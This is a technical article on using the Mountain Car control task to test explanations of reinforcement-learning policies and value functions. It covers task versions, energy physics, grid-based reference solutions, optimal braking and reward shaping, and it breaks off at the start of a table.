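# Mountain Car as a testbed for explaining reinforcement-learning policies and value functions

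## What Mountain Car is and why it is used to test explanations

Mountain Car is a small control problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A simulated car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the slope, so if it only accelerates toward the flag, it gets partway up, stops and rolls back. To reach the flag, it has to rock back and forth, gaining height on each swing.

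Researchers have used Mountain Car since the 1990s to test learning methods, and more recently to test methods of explaining what a trained agent does. The agent is usually a neural network with thousands of numerical parameters and no built-in explanation of its actions. Plausible explanations are easy to produce but hard to check. Checking them is feasible on Mountain Car because the problem is small enough for someone to work out the correct behaviour separately and compare.

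### The task and its vocabulary

The version most people now use comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page describes the car by two numbers, its position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). The flag stands at position 0.5. Each episode, or attempt, begins with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4 and ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. At every step the agent pushes left, pushes right, or leaves the engine off. Only the starting position is random. After that, the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

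Position and velocity together make up the *state*, the description of the situation at one step. Position alone would not be enough, because a car passing the bottom of the valley may be rolling left or right, and the two cases usually call for opposite pushes.

The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. Here it is −1 at every step, however close to the flag the car has come, so the only way to do better is to finish sooner. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives

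$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the return in Mountain Car is minus the number of steps. An episode in which the car reaches the goal in 120 steps has a return of −120, and one that ends at the 200-step limit without reaching the goal has a return of −200.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or give each action a probability. A simple example is the hand-written *velocity rule*, which is to always push in the direction the car is already moving. This reliably gets the car to the flag, though not by the fastest route.

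Two further functions describe what to expect from a policy. The *value function* $v^\pi(s)$ is the return expected from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The *Q-function* $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. In Mountain Car both have a plain meaning. Leaving the 200-step limit aside, and for a policy that fixes one action per state, $v^\pi(s)$ is minus the number of steps still to go, and

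$$q^\pi(s,a) = -1 + v^\pi(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. So if pushing left has a Q-value of −80 and pushing right one of −83, pushing right costs three extra steps. In few other tasks do these quantities come in units that a person can check by counting.

Position and velocity vary continuously, so no table can hold a separate entry for every state, and the agent has to approximate. For large problems, the usual solution is to represent the policy or the value function with a neural network (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). An agent whose network has several layers is a *deep agent*. One common design, the deep Q-network or DQN, approximates the Q-function; other designs learn a policy directly, often alongside a value function. Deep agents for Mountain Car are tiny by current standards but still hard to interpret. Kundu (2026),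 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained one with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It uses 4,547 weights to turn two numbers, position and velocity, into a choice among three actions.

The car can start by driving towards the flag, climbing as far as the engine will take it and then using the roll back down. The usual summary of the strategy, that the car "must first move away" from the goal (Sutton, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*), is true only in the sense that the car must move away at some point in the episode. Kundu compared five repaired versions of a failing policy, four of which sent the car left from rest. Backing up first added about 11 steps on average. In one episode out of 1,024, the car hit the wall at the left edge, lost its speed and ran out of time. An explanation such as "it reverses first to gain momentum" may therefore be false of a good agent.

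### From robot control to a standard benchmark

According to Gymnasium, Mountain Car comes from Andrew Moore's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control* (1990). Moore wanted a robot to learn control with no initial model of itself or its surroundings. His proposed system stores every experience and predicts what an action will do by looking up the closest earlier case.

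By the mid-1990s researchers were using Mountain Car to test whether an agent can reliably learn a value function when it has to approximate it. In 1995 Boyan and Moore reported a series of failures on simple tasks with continuous states, including Mountain Car. A year later Sutton reported good results on every task they had tried. Boyan and Moore had mostly used approximators in which each adjustment affects the whole state space, and had computed values offline for a fixed set of states from a known model. Sutton laid ten overlapping 9-by-9 grids over position and velocity, so that each adjustment affected only nearby states, and let the agent learn from the states it visited while driving. Sutton referred readers to a 1996 paper written with Satinder Singh for the details of the task. That paper is about eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back to earlier states and actions.

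Sutton's paper also contains an early example of examining what a Mountain Car agent has learned. It plots the agent's estimate of the number of steps to the goal as a surface over position and velocity at several moments in training, starting before the car had first reached the goal. Nobody called this explainable AI at the time, but it is still one of the more informative ways to examine such an agent.

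Readable policies came later, in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017). The paper describes evolving policies in the form of short algebraic equations and testing them on Mountain Car, a pole-balancing task and a simulated industrial plant. The intended applications were gas and wind turbines, where engineers are more willing to deploy a controller they can understand. Equations evolved directly for performance did better than equations fitted to imitate a neural network.

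Recent papers still use Mountain Car to test explanations. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) divides the state space into regions and uses a simple linear rule in each, on a version of the task where the agent sets the engine force freely. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) divides that force into 50 levels, trains a DQN, and reduces it to a linear policy with one readable weight per feature. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) takes a DQN controller that sometimes fails to reach the flag in time and looks for the cause of the failure.

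### What there is to explain

Someone who asks "Why did the agent do that?" may want different things explained. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour (mainly the expected return), and predictions of that outcome, which may come from the agent itself or an outside observer.

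Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. The direction on the sign explains the turn but not the length of the trip, since the route to the left is equally short. The distance doesn't affect the steering, but an observer could use it to predict how long the trip will take. So the same information can matter for one of the three and be irrelevant to another.

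Mountain Car also has states where the choice of action doesn't affect the return. A car arriving fast just below the flag will cross it on the next step whatever the last push is, even though position and velocity may fully determine which action the network picks. Inaccurate value predictions are more troublesome. Suppose an agent's value network outputs −70 in a state from which the car needs 90 more steps. An explanation of the −70 may describe the network entirely correctly and still mislead anyone who takes it for an account of how the drive will go. On this task, one can find the actual number of steps by running the simulator from that state.

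Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work using Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among inputs) often blurred these distinctions, and that none of it explained outcomes. I don't expect everyone in the field to accept their division as the natural one.

 

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify them. Saulières groups methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of steps or one action. This grouping is independent of the other division, and it matters less on Mountain Car than elsewhere because a single picture can show the chosen action in every state.

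Explanations also differ in form. A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a formula, fitted to imitate the trained agent. People read the surrogate instead of the network, so the accuracy of the explanation depends on the surrogate's *fidelity*, or how closely it matches the agent. Saulières counts 34 papers that build surrogates of a policy, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. A readable policy needs no surrogate, so fidelity is not a concern, but it may drive the car worse than a network would.

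An *attribution* assigns each input a number for its contribution to an action or a value estimate, without changing the agent. For a car rolling left at position −0.3, an attribution might divide the network's preference for pushing left into a part due to position and a part due to velocity. The *Shapley value* is an attribution that averages an input's contribution over every possible order of revealing the inputs. The result depends on what one assumes the agent would do with an input missing.

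The remaining form of explanation describes the computation that the weights carry out. Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a Mountain Car policy that never reached the flag, along with the task's source code and a record of one failed episode. One of the model's diagnoses, that the output layer favoured pushing right whatever the input, was correct. Kundu had trained the policy with a short-sighted reward for rightward progress, and it pushed right on every step. Explaining the weights adds to a description of behaviour, because two networks can drive identically but compute their decisions differently.

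### Why this task

The most practical reason is that the state has only two variables. A two-dimensional plot can therefore show the entire policy, with position on one axis, velocity on the other and a colour for each action. A similar plot can show the value function, with shading for the number of steps to go. Neither plot requires averaging out a variable or holding one fixed. Someone who proposes a surrogate can compare its plot with the agent's and see where they disagree.

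Having only two inputs, position and velocity, also makes attribution easier in Mountain Car. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that the computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added input, because it runs over all subsets of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, counting the empty one, so that part of the calculation can be done exactly.

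Researchers can also compute a near-optimal policy and value function for Mountain Car over a fine grid of states, because the rules of motion are known and deterministic. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 states, which a laptop handles easily. This *reference solution* lets researchers distinguish two faults that otherwise look alike, an explanation that misdescribes the agent and an accurate explanation of an agent that has learned something wrong.

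Kundu used Mountain Car and three other popular small tasks, which makes a comparison possible. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings the free end of a two-link arm above a line, using a motor at the joint between the links. In LunarLander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The returns below are averages over 100 episodes. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tasks. The trained agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, for 5 million steps, or 10 million on LunarLander.

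| Task | Inputs | Actions | Random actions | Trained with PPO | Hand-written controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 3 | −200.0 | −200.0 | −119.5 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 22.5 | 500.0 | not given |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 | −499.7 | −76.4 | not given |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | −187.4 | 266.1 | 256.6 |

Unlike CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, Mountain Car has a state space that fits on a flat plot. CartPole and Acrobot each have four state variables (Acrobot's six inputs encode two angles and two speeds of rotation), so a grid with 100 points per axis would need 100 million states for either. LunarLander would need far more, even though two of its eight inputs only record whether a leg is touching the ground. A plot for any of these three has to hold some variables fixed, so it doesn't show what the policy does when those variables take other values.

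Training takes little computing time, and Kundu trained all of these policies on one laptop. Learning can still be difficult. In the table, PPO on the unmodified Mountain Car reward did no better than random actions. An agent that never reaches the flag receives −200 every time, whatever it tries, so it has nothing to learn from. This is why descriptions of the task's difficulty conflict. Gymnasium's *Classic Control* page groups Mountain Car with relatively easy environments, while Packt's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* calls it quite challenging to explore, in contrast to CartPole. A good policy is simple to write down, but an agent is unlikely to find one by chance. In a separate experiment, Kundu did obtain a trained Mountain Car policy that averaged −116.5, after a million steps.

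The last reason is that the obvious strategy, driving towards the flag, fails. Kundu trained a policy to do exactly that, and it reached the flag in none of 1,024 episodes. In CartPole, by contrast, the obvious strategy of driving the cart under the falling pole is roughly what a good agent does, so a vague or invented explanation has a fair chance of sounding right. Obvious strategies also do poorly in Acrobot, where the better of two physically sensible swing-up rules averaged only −172.8, well short of the trained agent. Acrobot would make a good test too if its state were easier to draw.

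Mountain Car also shows that an explanation can predict most of a policy's actions and still miss why it outperforms a simpler rule. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote several networks for the task directly, without training. The best averaged a return of −103.7, against −119.5 for the velocity rule (push in the direction of motion) from the same starting positions. That network chose the same action as the velocity rule in 95% of the states it reached while driving, so the rule would describe most of its behavior but leave out whatever makes it about 16 steps faster.

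## Choosing a version of the task and computing its correct answer

"Mountain Car" refers to several tasks that share a valley and an underpowered car but differ in details that change the correct answer. Anyone checking an explanation therefore has to choose a version first. Gymnasium's three-action version is the most convenient because its return depends only on the number of steps.

### The standard rules of motion

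Write $x$ for the car's position, $v$ for its velocity and $a$ for the action, with $a=-1$ for a push to the left, $0$ for engine off and $+1$ for a push to the right. At each step the simulator computes

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The term with 0.001 is the engine, and the other is gravity, which pulls the car towards the valley floor at $x=-\pi/6$, or about −0.524. Gravity is strongest at $x=0$, where it is two and a half times as strong as the engine. Between about −0.39 and 0.39, a stopped car can't move uphill.

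After each update, Gymnasium clips velocity and position to their allowed ranges. The left edge, at −1.2, is an inelastic wall, so a car that hits it loses all its velocity. The same rule applies at the right edge, but the car never reaches it because the episode ends at the flag, at 0.5, and a single step covers at most 0.07.

The simulator updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to move the car. This order affects the difficulty of the task. If the simulator used the old velocity, a car rocking gently around the valley floor with its engine off would gain about 0.75% in energy at every step and double its energy in under 100 steps. With the standard order, the energy fluctuates slightly but doesn't build up.

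### How published versions differ

Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2021), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, remove the agent's engine-off action, so it can only accelerate left or right. In *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026), the agent has all three actions, but test episodes start at a random position and velocity, so the car is sometimes already moving fast or near the flag. *Cover Tree Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2013) also uses random starts, with a limit of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.999.

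Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* describes a second official version, in which the agent picks any force between −1 and 1. The engine is 50% stronger than the standard one, and the flag is lower on the hill, at position 0.45. This version also uses a different reward, which gives the agent 100 for reaching the flag and subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force at every step. OpenMDAO's *The Mountain Car Problem*, a worked example for engineering optimisation software, models the car's motion in continuous time instead of discrete steps.

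| Version | Actions | Start | Flag | Limit | Reward or objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, standard | 3 | at rest, −0.6 to −0.4 | 0.5 | 200 steps | −1 per step |
| Bishop and colleagues | 2 | at rest, −0.6 to −0.4 | 0.5 | 200 steps | −1 per step |
| *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* | 3 | random position and velocity | 0.5 | 200 steps | −1 per step |
| *Cover Tree Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* | 3 | random position and velocity | 0.5 | 1,000 steps | −1 per step, 0 on arrival |
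| Gymnasium, continuous | any force from −1 to 1 | at rest, −0.6 to −0.4 | 0.45 | 999 steps | +100 on arrival, −0.1 × force² per step |
| OpenMDAO | any force from −1 to 1 | at rest, −0.5 | 0.5 | none | shortest time |

Some differences between versions are harder to spot. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) uses the continuous task from OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, but puts the goal at 0.6, while Gymnasium's documentation puts it at 0.45. In *Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Dual Kernels* (2020), the car has to reach the flag and then stay near it, so it has to brake at the top. Gymnasium also lets users require a minimum speed at the flag. The example in its documentation sets this to 0.1, which the car can never reach because its speed is capped at 0.07.

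Results from different versions are on different scales. A drive of 100 steps earns −100 in the standard version. The same drive earns about −94.3 in the *Cover Tree* version because of its discount and arrival reward. In the continuous version, a car that uses full force for 100 steps and then arrives earns 90. Versions with the same rewards may also use different starting states, and an average over random positions and velocities includes many drives that take only a few steps.

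The two versions also reward failure differently. An agent that never reaches the flag gets −200 in the standard version whatever it does. In the continuous version, it gets roughly 0 if it sits still and less if it tries and fails. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent* identifies sitting still as a local maximum, where small changes to the policy only lower the return. The explanation "the agent has learned to save effort" could therefore be true of an agent trained on the continuous version, but it would make no sense for one trained on the standard version, where effort doesn't reduce the reward.

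### What the time limit does to the value function

The 200-step limit causes a subtler problem. Suppose the car is in a state $s$ from which the fastest drive to the flag takes $N(s)$ steps, and $k$ steps remain before the cut-off. If the cut-off counts as the end of the task, the best possible return from here is

$$v_k(s) = -\min\bigl(k,\,N(s)\bigr).$$

A state 90 steps from the flag has a value of −90 if the car is there at step 50. At step 150, the same position and velocity have a higher value, −50, only because the episode will end after 50 more penalties. Every action is then equally good, because none will get the car to the flag in time.

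With a hard time limit, the state includes the time left as well as position and velocity. An agent that observes only position and velocity can at best learn an average of the values at different times, weighted by how often it reaches a given position and velocity at each time. An explanation that divides this estimate between position and velocity can't attribute any of it to the time left.

There are two ways to handle the time limit. One is to give the agent the remaining time as a third input, but the value function then no longer fits on the flat plot that makes Mountain Car attractive. The other is to treat the cut-off as an interruption rather than an ending. Gymnasium supports this by distinguishing *termination* (the car reached the flag) from *truncation* (time ran out). On termination, no further rewards follow, so the learning target for the last step is −1. On truncation, the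 target is −1 plus the agent's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. The value function then means "steps to go" everywhere, as a reference solution requires.

The limit still distorts reported averages. A policy that would need 201 steps and one that would never arrive both score −200.

### The energy argument

A short piece of physics explains why the car has to swing and where the velocity rule comes from. It treats time as continuous, which is a good approximation to the step-by-step simulator. Define the car's energy as

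$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{0.0025}{3}\sin(3x).$$

The first part is energy of motion and the second is energy of height. Differentiating with respect to time and substituting the rules of motion gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v\bigl(0.001\,a - 0.0025\cos 3x\bigr) + 0.0025\,v\cos 3x = 0.001\,a\,v.$$

The gravity terms cancel. Gravity only converts speed into height and back, so the engine is the only source of new energy. The car loses energy when it hits the left wall, which stops it completely.

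The height part of $E$ is −0.00083 at the valley floor and +0.00083 at the flag, so the climb takes about 0.00166 units of energy. Since $v\,dt$ is distance travelled, the engine adds 0.001 for every unit of distance the car moves in the direction of the push, and removes the same amount for every unit it moves against the push. The direct route from the floor to the flag is 1.02 units long, so the engine can add at most 0.00102 along it, or 61% of the energy required. The car has to travel about 1.66 units in the direction of the push, which it can only do by going back and forth.

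The same calculation shows how far a car gets if it only pushes right. While $a$ stays at +1, the quantity $E - 0.001x$ doesn't change. For a car starting at rest on the valley floor, this quantity is −0.00031, and the car's speed returns to zero near $x=-0.24$, where the position terms alone equal that value again. The best starting position for this policy is −0.6, the far left of the start region, from which the car reaches about −0.15. From −0.4 it reaches only about −0.37 before rolling back.

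We can also calculate when a final push will succeed. The hardest point on the way up comes before the flag, at $x\approx0.39$, where the slope becomes gentle enough for the engine to overcome gravity again. Comparing $E - 0.001x$ at that point with its value elsewhere gives two thresholds. A car crossing the valley floor to the right can reach the flag on that swing by holding full power if and only if its speed exceeds about 0.037. A car at rest anywhere to the left of about −0.85 can reach the flag just by pushing right the whole way. An agent's plotted policy or values should show some change around these boundaries, and an explanation that puts the decisive boundary elsewhere is probably wrong.

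The velocity rule follows from $dE/dt = 0.001\,a\,v$. With $a$ limited to the range from −1 to 1, the energy grows fastest when $a$ has the same sign as $v$, which means pushing in the direction the car is moving. Under this rule, the engine never reduces the car's energy. If the car hits the left wall, it loses its velocity but keeps its height, and from −1.2 a steady push to the right is more than enough to reach the flag. The rule therefore gets the car to the flag eventually. Every episode starts at $v=0$, where there is no direction of motion to follow, so whoever writes the controller has to pick one. The choice to back up first accounts for the 11 extra steps that Kundu measured.

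The standard version's figures don't apply to the continuous version, which has a stronger engine and a lower flag. On the direct route from the valley floor, the engine supplies 89% of the energy needed to reach the flag, compared with 61% in the standard version. The car still can't drive straight up, but it needs much less of a run-up.

### Computing a near-optimal policy on a grid

The energy argument shows what the car has to do but not how to do it in the fewest steps. For that, researchers use *value iteration*, which works backwards from the flag. Bishop and colleagues did this for their two-action version to find out how good a policy could be. They divided position and velocity into 1,000 bins each, which gives a million cells. The computation goes like this:

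1. For each cell and each action, apply the rules of motion once, starting from the middle of the cell. Record which cell the car lands in, or that it has reached the flag.
2. Give every cell a value of 0.
3. Go through all the cells and replace each value with the best available one-step result,

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \bigl[-1 + V(s'_a)\bigr],$$

   where $s'_a$ is the cell that action $a$ leads to and the flag always has value 0.

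4. Repeat step 3 until the values stop changing.
5. In each cell, choose the action that gave the maximum.

After one sweep, every cell has the value −1. After two, cells one step from the flag still have −1 and all the others have −2. Correct values spread outwards from the flag by one step per sweep, and after $k$ sweeps each cell's value is exactly $-\min(k, N(s))$, as in the time-limit formula above. The procedure takes about as many sweeps as the slowest cell needs steps to reach the flag. With two actions, a sweep takes two million look-ups, which is a small computation. If rounding leaves some cells with no route to the flag, their values keep falling by one per sweep, so the procedure never finishes unless the program caps the number of sweeps or discounts slightly.

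The resulting policy scored −96 over 30 fixed starts, rounded up to a whole number. This is the score of one very good policy, and the true optimum on those starts is at least as good, although Bishop and colleagues call the score an upper bound on performance. The difference is small, but it affects the comparison with their best evolved policy, a handful of readable rules that averaged −96.17. Because of the rounding, it isn't clear which of the two policies scored higher.

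The grid introduces error by moving the car to the middle of its cell. Each cell is 0.0017 wide in position and 0.00014 wide in velocity, so this rounding changes the position by up to 0.00085 and the velocity by up to 0.00007. One push of the engine changes the velocity by 0.001, or about seven cells, so rounding doesn't erase the effect of an action. The errors accumulate over a drive of about 100 steps. They matter most where the car has barely enough energy for a final push, because a tiny change in velocity there determines whether it needs another swing.

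On a coarser grid, rounding can keep the car from moving. With 100 cells per axis, which is plenty for a plot, each position cell is 0.018 wide. If the program rounds to the middle of the cell, a car moving slower than 0.009 per step never leaves its position cell. In the fastest drive that OpenMDAO found from −0.5, the car stays below that speed throughout its first push, so the coarse grid would lose that part of the drive. The usual remedy is to interpolate between the four nearest grid points instead of rounding. The car then always makes progress, but the boundaries between actions blur slightly.

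The published −96 comes from a single grid resolution, so its error is unknown beyond the rounding to a whole step. One way to measure the error is to run the grid policy in the exact simulator and compare the number of steps it takes with the number computed on the grid. Another is to repeat the computation with cells half the size and see whether the answer changes.

A reference solution should also keep the value of every action, not only the best one. Time is counted in whole steps, so two actions often lead to the goal in the same number of steps. An agent that picks right where the reference picks left may therefore have made no mistake. The difference in Q-values shows whether the agent's choice delays reaching the goal, which a count of matching actions can't show.

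### Why the velocity rule is good but not optimal

The scores show that the velocity rule is not the optimal policy, though it is easy to mistake for it because it always works and can be derived from physics.

| Controller | Actions | Starts | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity rule (Kundu) | 3 | 100 | −119.5 |
| Median hand-constructed network (Kundu) | 3 | 100 | −110.1 |
| Best hand-constructed network (Kundu) | 3 | 100 | −103.7 |
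| Best evolved rules (Bishop and colleagues) | 2 | 30 | −96.17 |
| Grid policy from value iteration (Bishop and colleagues) | 2 | 30 | −96 |

Although results from different versions generally shouldn't be compared, the comparison in this table is safe. The two versions have the same rules of motion, start region, flag and reward, and the three-action car can match anything the two-action car achieves by ignoring its extra action. The best average for the standard version must therefore be about −96 or better, though the different sets of starts could change the figures slightly. On these figures, the velocity rule is about 23 steps worse than the best known policies, and Kundu's best network is about 8 steps worse.

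A few decisions account for most of the gap. The median network chose the same action as the velocity rule in 99% of the states it visited, but finished 9 steps sooner. It differs from the rule by a term that depends on the starting position. The best network also has a braking band, a set of states in which it pushes against the car's motion.

OpenMDAO's solution shows how braking saves time even though it loses energy. In continuous time, the fastest drive it found from rest at −0.5 takes 102.48 time units, each corresponding to one simulator step. This is higher than 96 because it is the time from a single start, while 96 is an average over the start region. The car uses full force throughout, pushing right, then left, then right again. It begins pushing left near −0.43, while it is still rolling right, and comes to a stop near −0.40. Then it accelerates left until about −0.92, pushes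 right while still rolling left, stops near −0.93 and drives to the flag.

From the same start, the energy equations give a quite different drive for the velocity rule. The car pushes right until it stops at about −0.27, then pushes left until it stops at about −1.17, almost at the wall. It reaches the flag at a speed of about 0.048, compared with 0.026 for the faster drive. Under the velocity rule, the car gains more energy than the climb requires, and gaining it takes time. The car is slow near a turning point, so the engine adds hardly any energy there whichever way it pushes. Braking early therefore loses very little energy and gets the car heading the other way sooner.

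OpenMDAO's answer comes from a numerical search that could in principle have settled on a drive that is only locally the best. But a short argument shows that the fastest drive must brake before it turns. Let $T(x,v)$ be the shortest possible time to the flag, which is minus the optimal value function in continuous time, and write $T_x$ and $T_v$ for its rates of change with position and velocity. Along the fastest drive, the time remaining falls by one unit per unit of time, and no other action makes it fall faster. This gives

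$$\min_{-1\le a\le 1}\Bigl[\,1 + v\,T_x + \bigl(0.001\,a - 0.0025\cos 3x\bigr)T_v\Bigr] = 0.$$

The action appears only in the product $0.001\,a\,T_v$, so the best choice is full force to the right where extra velocity would shorten the drive ($T_v<0$) and full force to the left where it would lengthen it ($T_v>0$). The force changes direction where $T_v=0$. There the equation reduces to $v\,T_x=-1$, which is impossible if $v=0$. The fastest drive therefore never switches at the instant when the car stops, which is when the velocity rule switches.

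The direction of the switch follows as well. Differentiating the equation with respect to $v$ shows that $T_v$ changes along the drive at the rate $-T_x$, which at a switch equals $1/v$. If the car is moving right, $T_v$ is rising through zero, so the push changes from right to left. If the car is moving left, the reverse happens. Either way the change of push is a braking one. (The argument assumes that $T$ is smooth along the drive and that the car stays clear of the wall and the speed limit, as OpenMDAO's does.)

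Bishop and colleagues lost little by removing the engine-off action, because the equation also implies that the fastest drive in continuous time never uses it. In a simulator with discrete time steps, switching the engine off for a step might occasionally help the timing, but by very little.

An agent that pushes against the car's motion isn't necessarily making an error. A fast agent should brake briefly before each change of direction, and a surrogate that smooths away this braking will describe a slower policy.

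### The exact solution of 2026

Huber, Unger and colleagues (2026) solved the task analytically in *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem*. They presented the work on 7 July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, *Oral 2E Reinforcement Learning*). In the abstract, they describe the optimal control as "quite simple" and report that modern reinforcement-learning agents are far from it. According to Salzburg University of Applied Sciences' *ICML 2026* (2026), nobody has known how far existing methods were from the optimum on many standard benchmarks, and an exact solution makes that distance measurable.

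This result, like every other Mountain Car result, depends on the version of the task. The average return listed for Huber and colleagues' policies, 98.74, is on Gymnasium's continuous version, whose correct answer is very different from the standard version's. The continuous version has no penalty for time as long as the car arrives within 999 steps, but each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force from the return. A car that uses full force for 80 steps loses 8 points, so the full-power drive that is best in the standard version is wasteful here.

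The energy equation suggests that the car should push gently, with the most force at the bottom of each swing, where it is fastest, and take as many swings as time allows. In this version the engine adds energy at the rate $0.0015\,a\,v$, and the penalty grows with $a^2$. For any given sequence of velocities, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the penalty for adding a fixed amount of energy is smallest when the force is proportional to the velocity. This is only a rough guide, because changing the force also changes the velocities, but it agrees with the remark that the optimal control is simple.

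Huber and colleagues measure the shortfall of trained agents as *regret*, the optimal return minus the return achieved. They replaced the agents' neural networks with Chebyshev policies, which are built from a family of polynomials, and cut the regret by a factor of 4.18 with 277 times fewer parameters. That figure comes from the abstract and is safer than the factor of six in the university's announcement, which doesn't specify the comparison.

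The gap is modest in absolute terms. No policy in the continuous version can earn 100, because pushing the car reduces the return, so a policy that averages 98.74 has a regret below 1.26. If the factor of 4.18 refers to the same comparison, the neural networks had a regret below 5.3 and averaged above 94.7. Those agents would be reaching the flag nearly every time but losing a few more points than necessary. Their returns would look almost perfect on a chart, and without the exact solution for comparison, an explanation that treated them as optimal would go unchallenged.

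For the standard version, the reference is still the grid policy, which scores about −96. An exact formula for the drive that takes the least effort doesn't give the fastest drive, and an agent trained on one version can look badly wrong when judged by the correct answer to the other.

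## Training an agent and reading its value function

Once the correct answer is fixed, the next step is to train an agent. The training method affects which states the agent learns about and what its value estimates measure, so it matters for any later explanation.

### Getting an agent to see the flag

An untrained agent pushes roughly at random, and random pushes mostly cancel out. If the three actions are equally likely, the engine adds an average of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 0.001^2$, or about $3.3\times10^{-7}$, units of energy per step. Over 200 steps this comes to 4% of the energy needed for the climb, so a random agent almost never reaches the flag.

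Kundu trained the agent with PPO, which learns from differences between outcomes. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than a value network predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. It also limits how much one update can change the policy. When every episode returns −200, PPO has no differences to learn from, and Kundu's agent was no better after 5 million steps than after 100,000.

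There is little to explain in such an agent. Kundu measured the entropy of a failed policy's choices at 1.097, just below the maximum of 1.099, which occurs when all three actions are equally likely. An attribution method would still return numbers for this network, but they would explain a preference barely distinguishable from chance. The correct value plot for the agent is flat because, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the time limit treated as an interruption, the return from practically every state is $-1/(1-0.99)=-100$.

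A common remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for partial progress, but it can easily teach the wrong behavior. Kundu's always-right policy came from a reward of 10 per unit of rightward movement. An agent that gives much more weight to the near future is rewarded immediately for driving right and barely counts the later benefit of backing up. The same reward seems harmless without discounting, because a car that rolls back loses what it earned and the total depends only on where it ends up.

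There is a safer form of shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, set it to 0 at the flag, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Over a drive of $T$ steps the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it doesn't change how successful drives from that state rank. In Mountain Car, a scaled version of the car's energy is a natural choice for $\Phi$. Shaping does change the agent's value function, from $v(s)$ to $v(s)-\Phi(s)$, so anyone who interprets the new values as steps to go will be wrong unless they add $\Phi(s)$ back.

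Exploration can be improved without changing the reward. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained DQN agents that always acted at random on their first visit to a state and did so a little less often on each later visit, down to 5% of the time. The agents therefore kept experimenting in unfamiliar states after they had settled on an action in familiar ones. Two versions, saved after 2,300 and 3,400 episodes, had average returns of −146.5 and −141.3. Both are competent but take about 45 to 50 more steps than the reference solution, so a faithful explanation of either would describe a rather slow policy.

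Sutton trained the agent without random actions. It started with an estimate of 0 for every action in every state, which is optimistic because every real return is negative. Each visit to a state lowered its estimate, so unvisited states had higher estimates and the agent went to them. Sutton also started each episode in a random state, which made the flag easier to find than from Gymnasium's starts near the valley floor.

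### Reading the value surface

A surface plot of the value function shows the agent's value, with the sign reversed, at each point on a grid of positions and velocities. The height of the surface is the estimated number of steps to the flag. For a DQN agent, the value at a point is the largest of its three Q-values.

A PPO agent estimates values with a separate network, the *critic*, which helps train the agent but doesn't choose its actions. A plot of the critic shows these estimates, but explains the agent's actions only indirectly. Kundu saved only the networks that choose actions, so nobody can plot the critics for those agents.

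Discounting also distorts the heights. With $\gamma=0.99$, the height for a drive of $N$ steps is $(1-0.99^N)/0.01$, so 52 steps appear as 41 and 91 steps as 60. Inverting the formula recovers the number of steps.

The optimal surface has a spiral shape, which is easiest to see by following one drive. Suppose the car crosses the valley floor moving right at 0.036, just too slowly to reach the flag on this swing. From the energy equations, the fastest drive goes roughly as follows. (The equations treat time as continuous; the simulator's whole steps shift the figures slightly.)

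| Point on the drive | Position | Velocity | Steps to go |
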